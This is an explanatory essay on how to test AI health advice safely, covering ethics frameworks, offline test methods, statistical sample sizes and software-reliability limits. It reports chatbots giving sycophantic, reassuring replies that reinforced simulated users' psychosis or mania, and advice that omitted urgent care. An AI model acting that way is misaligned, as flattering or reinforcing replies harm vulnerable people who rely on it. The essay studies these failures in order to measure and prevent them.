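# Testing AI advice on people: the ethics and limits of live trials

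## Why AI advice is hard to test without putting people at risk

An AI adviser is an AI system that affects the world mainly through what people decide to do after reading its output. Examples include a chatbot that answers a question about chest pain and a program that suggests how to pay off a debt, but not a self-driving car, which steers itself. People already use AI advisers to make serious decisions. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 25% use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

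One way to check whether AI advice is safe is to read the answers and mark them. Medicine has a stronger method, which is to try the treatment on people and see what happens. The equivalent for an AI adviser is a live trial, a planned test in which real people may act on the advice while the organisers record outcomes for a stated purpose. The organisers run the trial because they don't yet know whether the advice is bad, and if it is, it hurts the people taking part.

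### Advice does nothing until someone acts on it

Advice has an effect only through the person who gets it, which makes it harder to test safely than a drug or a machine. A tablet contains the same dose whoever swallows it, and a chemist can learn a good deal about a drug before any patient takes it. An engineer can load a crane with concrete blocks until something bends, with nobody standing underneath. The difference is one of degree, because patients skip doses and drivers misuse machines.

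AI advice can go wrong at several points. The person may leave out the one detail that matters, such as chest pain spreading to the left arm, and the system answers only the question it received. The person may then take "see a doctor if it gets worse" as permission to wait. People can ignore a wrong answer and come to no harm, or die because they misunderstood a medically correct one.

Grading an AI's answers is not enough to measure the harm its advice causes, because harm also depends on how many people follow the advice. Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer to 2% of requests, half the people who get one follow it, and one in five of those comes to serious harm. That makes 20 harms per 10,000 requests. A newer version is wrong only 1% of the time, but it writes so convincingly that everyone follows its advice. It still causes 20 harms per 10,000 requests, although a test of its answers alone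 would show that the error rate had halved.

There is little data on how many people follow a chatbot's advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 followed the advice and 12 cross-checked it, both lower shares than for search engines or health websites. The sample of chatbot users was very small, their behaviour was self-reported, and chatbots have since become better and more familiar. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that everyone follows the advice or that everyone checks it, either of which would make testing easy.

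The safety of an answer also depends on who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put general questions about health and money to three leading chatbots of that year, and had another AI model score the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. With no information about the asker, the judge model scored the answers about 5, "safe". Given a profile of a highly vulnerable person, someone with little money, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to, it scored the same answers about 3, "somewhat unsafe". When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question, as users might do themselves, the gap did not fully close.

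The researchers call the work exploratory and did not validate the judge model against human experts, so the exact scores deserve little weight. The study was also an offline test, meaning that nobody acted on the advice. Such a test can show that an answer would be dangerous for a certain kind of person, but not how often that kind of person asks or what they do next. Only real use can show whether the advice is safe in practice, but a cautious health service would like that evidence before it lets anyone use the system.

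### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the general version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

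The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects only become evident once people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their social and economic life. The ignorance in the first half of the dilemma is therefore not just due to laziness or haste.

The second half can still apply to AI advisers. An operator can switch off a chatbot in minutes, unlike a motorway network, but whatever the chatbot replaced takes longer to restore. If a health service closes its nurse telephone line because callers have moved to the AI adviser, and the nurses find other jobs, there will be no nurse line to go back to when a bad result comes in two years later.

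Collingridge thought that control was still possible. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing how deeply it becomes entrenched. He also thought that many small units leave more room to change course than a few very large ones. For the health service, keeping options open would mean continuing to pay for the telephone line while the evidence comes in, although closing it is probably the first saving that a finance department will propose.

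### New technology as a social experiment

Much of the work since Collingridge has tried to predict the effects of technology earlier. The Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, doubts that prediction can be enough. He argues that no amount of effort will prevent all surprises, and that attention drifts towards thrilling but very unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", the self-copying nanorobots that consume the planet. Introducing a new technology is, in his view, already a social experiment. He proposes treating it as one and running it responsibly, by introducing the technology gradually, watching its effects and correcting course.

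On his definition, a technology is experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks straightforwardly from that experience. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was experimental, while a new bridge of a known design is not. Some technologies are experimental only in part. In fifty years of nuclear power, operators have learned a great deal about running reactors but very little about storing waste for 10,000 years. AI advisers also seem to be partly experimental. Years of using chatbots for recipe questions provide little experience of using them to decide who should go to hospital, and a new model makes part of the old record out of date.

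To work out when such an experiment is acceptable, van de Poel reviewed three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. He grouped their rules under the four standard principles of medical ethics and adapted them to technology, producing sixteen conditions.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits remains. The organisers monitor data and risks while respecting privacy, are able and willing to adapt or stop, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, stay flexible enough to avoid lock-in, and do not undermine resilience. |
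| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment is clear. |
| Respect for autonomy | Subjects have information about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body approves it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or gain particularly from the technology. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible or, failing that, brings compensation. |

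Van de Poel does not require individual informed consent, which is central to medical research. He thinks it is unworkable when nobody can identify in advance the people a technology will affect, and when the facts those people would need are not yet known. The first reason applies better to a power station than to an AI adviser, whose users arrive one at a time and can give or refuse consent before they start.

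He also drops the medical codes' requirement to weigh benefits against risks, arguing that nobody has the numbers to do so. That leaves only the condition that some benefit is reasonable to expect, which is weak because almost any developer could meet it. There is a good case for requiring more when experts can estimate even rough probabilities for the outcomes.

Van de Poel intends each condition on the list to apply unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, so two reviewers can agree that a trial risks lock-in and still disagree about whether to approve it.

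### An ordinary release is also an experiment

A company that releases an AI adviser to the public exposes people to advice whose effects it does not know, just as a live trial does. But the release has no control group of comparable people who don't use the adviser, and no stopping rule, which is a condition for halting that the organisers fix in advance. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether a hundred hospital admissions among users are more or fewer than there would have been anyway. The company can still withdraw the product after bad news, but without a stopping rule it decides under commercial pressure how much bad news justifies doing so.

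Philosophers disagree about whether a public release should be called an "experiment". The *Editors' Overview* of a journal issue on the subject reports that Sven Ove Hansson wants to distinguish scientific experiments from mere observation, and by that standard a release hardly qualifies. In *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article on biofuels, an experiment has an explicit aim of learning and people can call it off. Some critics think the label is irrelevant. But *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes generative AI as an extreme case of unregulated experimentation on the public. The choice of word matters less than how a release compares with a live trial. Anyone who rejects a trial because it exposes people to untested advice has at least as much reason to reject a release, which usually exposes more people and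 produces less knowledge.

The public can object to a trial of AI advice even when people can already use similar technology outside one. In January 2023 Koko, a company that offers mental health services, tested replies generated by the language model GPT-3 on thousands of its users. *Shaping the Emerging Norms of Using Large Language Models in Social Computing* (2023) recounts that people questioned the consent process and the legitimacy of trying an unproven technology on real users. The co-founder later explained that users knew a bot had co-written the messages, but this did not resolve all the concerns. At the time, anyone in distress could already use ChatGPT, which had opened to the public a few weeks earlier.

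That release now reaches very many people. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of US adults were using AI chatbots in June 2026. In August 2024, 33% had ever used one. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% use them for health, and a separate poll by the health policy organisation KFF, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year. More than 300 million people worldwide bring health-related questions to ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), up from 230 million six months earlier (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026).

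OpenAI released its dedicated health feature in stages, first to a small group of early users in January 2026 and then generally in the US in July. It learned from the early users that more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside the special health area, which no benchmark could have shown. OpenAI therefore made the feature available across all conversations. The July announcement also reports testing by physicians and improved benchmark results, but gives no figures on what happened to people who acted on the answers.

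User satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of Americans who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% call it unhelpful. But people whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured will also be satisfied at first. Users also don't represent the general public. Among adults under 30, 44% use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over, so releasing a chatbot provides the least evidence about the age group in which serious illness is most common.

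A live trial has to compare the AI adviser with the status quo, meaning what people would do or receive without it, and that now includes the chatbots they already use. KFF found that most people who turn to chatbots for health want quick advice, but that trouble affording or reaching care also plays a part, especially among younger adults. For some of these people, the alternative may be another chatbot, or nothing. A trial that compared the adviser with a prompt doctor's appointment would use a standard of care they cannot get. If the adviser is better than what they do have, delaying access to it also harms them.

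### A running example

In an invented example, a health service is considering an AI adviser that tells people with new symptoms whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. It would handle 10,000 requests a month. Without the adviser, the same 10,000 cases lead to 10 serious harms, meaning avoidable hospital admissions or worse. Experts who have studied the system give a 70% chance that it would lead to 5 serious harms per 10,000 cases and a 30% chance that it would lead to 30. So the adviser would probably halve serious harms but might triple them.

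## What can be learned before anyone acts on the advice

The health service in the example can learn a lot about its AI adviser before any patient relies on it. The table lists six kinds of offline test, roughly from least to most realistic. The more realistic tests tend to cost more, so it makes sense to start with the cheaper ones.

| Test | What it measures | Main cost | Who could be hurt | What it cannot show |
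|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Knowledge, when the case is complete | A little computing | Nobody | Whether the system asks for a missing fact |
| Expert grading | Quality of written answers | Experts' time | Nobody | Whether people understand and follow the answers |
| Simulated users | Behaviour over a whole conversation | Computing, and experts to check the scoring | Nobody | How real people talk and decide |
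| Actors playing patients | Whether the system draws out the facts | Training and paying actors | Actors, if a role is distressing | What patients leave out when they have no script |
| Role-played scenarios | What ordinary people conclude from the advice | A few pounds per person | Participants who remember bad advice | What people do when they are ill and frightened |
| Silent running | Accuracy on the real mix of cases | Access to records, and follow-up | Patients whose records leak, or whose danger only the system noticed | Anything that happens after a person reads the advice |

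### Exam questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. MedQA, one of the most popular in medicine, consists of questions from medical licensing exams. In September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence, which makes AI tools for clinicians, became the first to score 100% on it, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). MedQA can still identify weak systems but can no longer distinguish between the best ones. Its questions are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

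A bigger problem is that whoever wrote the exam question has already worked out which facts matter and included them, so a model can get every question right without having to ask a patient anything. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the stage that such questions skip, in which a doctor finds out what is going on by asking. That stage is a large part of medicine. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, which the paper cites, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

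### Expert grading

Experts can read and rate a system's answers to realistic questions. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others used to giving advice compared popular human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI replies, and rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to please people rather than give them objective guidance. But these ratings only measure how good the advice looks. The people who wrote the posts never tried the AI's suggestions, so nobody knows whether they would have become more disciplined.

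In health, graders often decide the right answers before the test. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each and set the correct urgency for each on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Anyone can repeat such a test on a new model, but a partial replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), concluded that the test's format affects how often a model appears to fail. Before rejecting a model over one low score, a health service should check that the model also fails on questions like those its patients would type.

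### What a severe-harm rate means

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, a benchmark that grades medical advice by the harm it could do. The researchers chose 100 cases across ten specialties from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists. They changed details so that nobody could identify the patients, and made ten variants of each case. They then listed a total of 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic.

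Three doctors rated every action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three gave the action the same extreme rating. An AI grader compares each model's written plan with the ratings, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

The latest version of the study, with tests from May and June 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. The share of cases in which a system's advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models.

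Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe their chosen cases and scoring scheme, not real events. The best system's 2.9% therefore doesn't mean 290 severe harms per 10,000 patients, which would be far more than the 10 serious harms per 10,000 under the status quo in the running example. Doctors had found the test cases difficult enough to send to a specialist, and most questions to a symptom service are easier. The grader was also strict, often marking an action as missing when the model's answer implied it without stating it. And a missing action hurts a patient only if nobody else supplies it and the illness then gets worse.

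The same benchmark score can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people follow bad advice and how often it hurts them. As a rough calculation, suppose one in ten of the health service's requests is as hard as a NOHARM case, and the adviser makes a severe error in 2.9% of those. That is 29 severe errors per 10,000 requests. If half the people follow the bad advice, about the share in Yun and Bickmore's small survey, and one in ten of those comes to serious harm, about 1.5 people are seriously harmed. If everyone follows it and half come to serious harm, the figure is 14.5. The first figure is far below the status quo and the second is above it. Neither includes mistakes on easier requests.

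The score is more useful for comparing systems on the same cases. A health service choosing between advisers with error rates of 3% and 20% has a good reason to prefer the first. Most of the severe errors are omissions, so the service's own reviewers should look hardest for what an answer leaves out, such as when the patient should come back.

### Simulated users

Some problems with AI advice can appear only over a whole conversation, so researchers test conversations cheaply by having one AI model play the user while another gives the advice. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used this method for mental health. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, psychosis or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations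 with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. The researchers told the simulated users to stay in character but try to provoke a safety failure, and limited each conversation to ten exchanges. Another model scored the chatbots' replies.

The chatbots' behaviour became more worrying as the conversations went on, especially with users who had psychosis or mania. Risk was highest when normally supportive replies, such as agreement or reassurance, reinforced the user's condition. Tests of single answers would tend to miss this. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok, though the audit included no chatbots released in 2026.

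The best argument for simulated users is that they cannot be hurt. It would be hard to justify asking someone in a manic episode to chat with a system to see whether it made them worse. The simulation was also fairly convincing, as 27 clinicians judged only 1% of 488 exchanges to be clearly artificial. But plausible conversations aren't necessarily common, and these users were trying to make the chatbot fail, so a health service can't use the results to estimate how often its patients would run into the same failures or to predict what they would do afterwards.

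### Actors playing patients

Medical schools test students with actors who have learned a patient's symptoms and history, and developers can test an AI adviser the same way. The actor reveals some facts only when asked, so the test shows whether the system asks for them. Google tested its diagnostic chatbot AMIE with actors before trying it on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes the trial with real patients, which took place in a primary care clinic.

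Actors type like people and can misunderstand a question, which makes them more realistic than simulated users. But they work from a script that lists their symptoms. A real patient may not think a stiff neck is worth mentioning, or may be too embarrassed to say how much they drink.

### Role-played scenarios with the public

The main evidence that good offline scores do not carry over to users comes from a study at the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having symptoms at home. One of the ten scenarios was a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action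 for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models and then repeated the experiment with simulated users.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
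|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

The transcripts show where the conversations went wrong. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models still named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often didn't include it in their final answer. On average a model offered about two possible conditions, only a third of which were right, and people were poor at choosing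 between them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Offline tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

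Simulated users were not much better as a guide. For choosing the right action, when simulated users scored ten points higher on a scenario, real people scored only two or three points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulated users were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. So simulated users as a group may be a poor model of the public even if clinicians find each conversation believable, as they did in the mental health audit.

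The experiment took place in late 2024, and today's models are far stronger. A better model may not close the gap, because it still has to work with what the user types. The evidence from newer models comes from doctors. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 doctors cases from NOHARM, with GPT-5.4 available for some of them. The doctors did better with AI than without it, but worse than leading models working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans.

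Other users have gained much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those using a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to type in, and they can often tell whether a suggested diagnosis fits. The gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform with it therefore seems to depend heavily on the user and the task. Bean's figures may not apply to members of the public using a 2026 model, but the gap may remain, so the health service would have to measure it for its own adviser.

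Scenario studies are cheap and fairly safe. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, and nobody had the illness they were reading about. Chess experiments with deceptive advisers are safe for a similar reason, since a player who takes a bad tip loses only a game. But participants in the medical study felt none of the fear and urgency of a real emergency. The researchers recommend moving to more realistic conditions once a model succeeds in scenarios like these.

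Role-play also lets researchers knowingly show people wrong advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 200 adults on a campus in Bangalore screenshots of paired chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each pair, both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended treatment that followed medical guidelines and the other recommended what many local doctors prescribe, such as antibiotics for the cold, which do nothing against a virus.

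Most of the first 100 participants preferred the chatbot that recommended the wrong treatment. For the next 100, the researchers added a sentence to the correct advice, acknowledging the local habit and explaining why it was unsuitable. Preferences then shifted towards the correct advice. An expert grader would have given the original version of the correct advice full marks, but most of the people it was for would have rejected it.

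The researchers used screenshots so that everyone compared the same conversations, without the variation of live chat. Screenshots also protected people, because in a live trial of the two chatbots, parents might have given a toddler a medicine that is unsuitable for children under two. Some risk remains, because a participant could go home believing the bad advice, so anyone who runs such a study should tell participants at the end which advice was wrong. The advice people say they would accept may also differ from the advice they follow with a sick child at home.

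### Silent running on real cases

In silent running, the system works on real cases but the people concerned never see its advice. The health service could try this on its telephone line. Nurses would advise callers as usual, while the AI adviser received a transcript of each call and stored its own recommendation. After a month the service would have recommendations on 10,000 real cases, including callers who ramble or have three illnesses at once, whom scenario writers tend to leave out. If the adviser disagreed with the nurses in 400 of them, doctors could review those 400 in detail.

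Because the nurse has asked all the questions, this method doesn't test whether an AI adviser meant to hold a conversation would have obtained the same information itself. Outcomes are also hard to interpret. If a nurse sent a caller to hospital in time, the records will show no serious harm, even if the AI adviser would have told that caller to stay at home. Reviewers have to judge what would have happened, which brings back some of the guesswork of expert grading.

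Silent running also raises an ethical problem. Suppose the system flags a probable heart attack in a caller the nurse has told to rest. If the recommendation stays in a sealed file until the end of the month, the caller may die of a condition the health service had on record. It is better for a doctor to check the most urgent disagreements straight away. That changes what happens to those callers, but the file still shows what the nurse and the system each recommended.

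A cheaper alternative is to test the advice on old cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested an online symptom checker on vignettes based on real patients, whose cases had been reported to the authorities because someone had misjudged their urgency. The checker's accuracy was 91%, and its safety score was 94%. These results are encouraging because people had already misjudged these cases. But the set included only human mistakes, so it cannot show where the checker would go wrong on cases that people judged correctly. The health service needs to know about those errors too, because a checker that catches half the nurses' errors could still add more of its own.

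### When only a live trial will do

A live trial is justified only for questions that none of these tests can answer. The organisers can write down each question the trial is meant to settle, the result that would change their decision, and the simplest offline test that could produce that result. If such a test exists and they haven't run it, they are not ready to expose anyone to the advice. This is a practical version of van de Poel's condition that there be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks.

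In the running example, experts give a 30% chance that the adviser would triple serious harms. The health service should ask them how that would happen. If they fear that the adviser misses rare emergencies even when it has all the facts, graded cases can test that. If they think it will fail to ask whether chest pain spreads to the arm, actors playing patients can check. If they expect people to take "see a doctor if it gets worse" as permission to wait, role-play costing a few thousand pounds will give an early indication. Silent running can show whether the adviser performs well on the service's own mix of patients.

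Offline tests will leave some fears about the advice unresolved. No scenario can reproduce the situation of a man who is awake at three in the morning with chest pain, doesn't want to go to hospital and has just read something reassuring. Finding out whether patients would stop ringing the nurse, or whether hospital admissions would go up or down, requires people to act on the advice.

A cautious organisation could misuse the rule by always finding one more offline test to run. Requiring that a test's result could change the decision guards against this. If another thousand simulated conversations would not change the experts' 30% estimate, running them only delays the answer.

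## How many people a trial needs to show that advice is safe

Serious harm from advice is usually rare, so a small trial can easily miss it. In the running example, the bad version of the adviser triples serious harms, yet there is a 41% chance that it would cause none in a trial of 300 requests. The number of requests a trial needs depends on how rare the harm is and on what the organisers want to show.

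### The rule of three

Suppose that every request has the same probability p of leading to serious harm, and that the outcome of one request does not affect any other. The probability that a single request leads to no harm is 1 - p, so the probability that n requests in a row lead to none is (1 - p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

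(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05, which is about -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very close to -p, so p is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore states that if no harm occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or have not yet had a disaster of their own.

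| Harm-free cases | Harm rates ruled out | Same limit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Above about 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% | 1 |

A small number of cases without harm is weak evidence that advice is safe. Utah uses 250 cases as a review threshold in its trial of an AI that renews prescriptions, but 250 cases without harm are compatible with a rate of more than 100 harms per 10,000 cases.

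The rule works only when no harms have been observed. One harm in 3,000 cases raises the upper limit from 10 to about 16 per 10,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that this makes the rule awkward for comparing two treatments, because often one will have caused some harm and the other none.

### What the health service could show

If the adviser handles 3,000 requests without a serious harm, the upper limit on its rate of serious harm is 10 per 10,000, the same as the current rate. The health service could then conclude that the adviser is probably no worse than what people have now, but not that it is better.

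The good version of the adviser causes 5 serious harms per 10,000 requests, or an average of 1.5 in 3,000, so it would have only a 22% chance of causing none in the trial. A health service that insisted on zero serious harms would therefore have a 78% chance of rejecting a system that halves serious harm.

To show that the adviser really does halve serious harms, the service needs a control arm. It would randomly assign some people to the adviser and leave the others with the status quo. Researchers commonly use a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means that the trial would find a difference 5% of the time if there were none, and would detect a real halving 80% of the time. If the harm rates in the two arms are p1 and p2, the number of requests needed in each arm is about

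n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × [p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)] / (p1 - p2)^2

For rates of 10 and 5 per 10,000, the trial would need about 47,000 requests in each arm. At 10,000 requests a month, filling both arms would take more than nine months. If the adviser were the bad version and nobody stopped the trial early, the 47,000 requests in its arm would lead to about 141 serious harms, 94 more than under the status quo.

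A much smaller trial is enough if it only has to distinguish between the two possibilities the experts described, 5 or 30 serious harms per 10,000 requests. These rates are far enough apart to tell which is right with 3,000 requests, in which the good version of the adviser would cause 1.5 serious harms on average and the bad version 9. If the service sets a pass mark of at most four harms, the good version would pass 98% of the time and the bad version 5.5%. If the adviser is the bad version, the trial would cause about six extra serious harms instead of the larger trial's 94.

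The pass mark's usefulness depends on the experts' two scenarios. An adviser as dangerous as the status quo would pass 82% of the time, and one that doubled serious harms would pass 29%. Passing is good evidence that the adviser doesn't triple harm, but weak evidence that it improves on the status quo.

| What the service wants to know | Comparison | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the good or the bad version? | None, with a pass mark of four harms | 3,000 |
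| Does the adviser triple serious harms? | Control arm | 7,800 per arm |
| Is it at most 5 harms per 10,000 worse than the status quo? | Control arm | 11,800 per arm, if it actually halves harms |
| Does it halve serious harms? | Past records | 25,000 |
| Does it halve serious harms? | Control arm | 47,000 per arm |

The third row is a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether something new is worse than the old by more than a fixed margin. It needs a quarter as many requests as the last row, but somebody has to decide that 5 extra harms per 10,000 would be tolerable.

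The design in the fourth row needs fewer requests because it gives everyone the adviser and compares the results with last year's records. That works only if nothing else has changed. A mild winter could make the adviser look better than it is, and a nurses' strike could make it look worse.

### Why real trials need more people

All these numbers assume that requests are independent, which they aren't if the same person asks three times about the same headache or half the town has the same flu. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m - 1)r, where m is the number of requests in each cluster and r is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. If the trial takes 100 requests from each of 30 towns and r is only 0.01, the design effect is about 2, so the 3,000 requests provide about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. A clean record would then rule out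 only rates above 20 per 10,000, twice the status quo.

A trial can also be large enough for the public as a whole but too small for the people most at risk. If people over 80 make 150 of the 3,000 requests and none of them comes to harm, the upper limit for that group is still 200 per 10,000. An adviser that seriously harmed one in 200 of them would add only 2.5 harms per 10,000 to the overall rate, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Organisers who want to know the risk to a particular group need to recruit enough of its members to count their harms separately.

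Some harm appears only after follow-up ends. A 30-day follow-up will miss a cancer that spreads because the adviser attributed someone's weight loss to stress. If follow-up catches only half of all serious harms, 3,000 requests with no observed harm rule out rates above 20 per 10,000, instead of the 10 per 10,000 they would rule out if it caught them all. The organisers can follow people for longer, or use a surrogate outcome such as agreement with a doctor, which is quicker to measure but may not track harm.

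The longer a trial runs, the more likely the developer is to change the model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix for one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make the software. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. On a strict reading, every update resets the count of harm-free requests to zero. If 3,000 harm-free requests are spread evenly over three versions of the adviser, the upper limit on the harm rate for each version is 30 per 10,000, which is as high as the rate the experts feared.

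Restarting the count from zero seems excessive if the developer has changed only the greeting, but reasonable if the underlying model is new. The service could leave the adviser unchanged during the trial, but patients would then keep using a version with known faults after a better one was ready. A compromise is to agree in advance which changes count as a new version.

### Software that must almost never fail

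Some engineers need far lower failure rates than a health service does. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would still expect to wait 114 years. Even then, one failure would be far too few for a good estimate.

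Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test failures in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

They also concluded that an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. On this evidence alone, the observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds of another billion. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean requests would give the health service only even odds that the next 3,000 would also be clean.

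AI advisers can still be tested despite these arguments. In the running example, the status quo causes one serious harm per 1,000 requests, a rate that a trial can measure. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected that other writers had credited them with fixed numerical limits on what testing can show. They wrote that the limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and how much testing someone can do.

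The arguments do apply to very rare harms. To rule out a rate above one death per million requests, the health service would need three million requests without a death, which would take 25 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that are slow in normal use but that testers can run quickly. If a system normally receives one input a month, and testing an input takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. This exception doesn't cover live trials of AI advice. An AI adviser can answer a month's questions in an afternoon, but a live trial measures what happens to people afterwards. If a patient waits three days before going to hospital, the testers have to wait too.

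Simulated patients remove that delay. But as Littlewood and Strigini observed about cheap simulation in general, people then have to worry whether the test set-up and the method of judging the answers are trustworthy. The Oxford study gives good reason to worry, since its simulated users were a poor guide to what real people did.

### The evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because their developers faced the same problem and have since gathered a lot of real-world evidence. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to show they were safe, using the rates for human drivers in the US as the benchmark.

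| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
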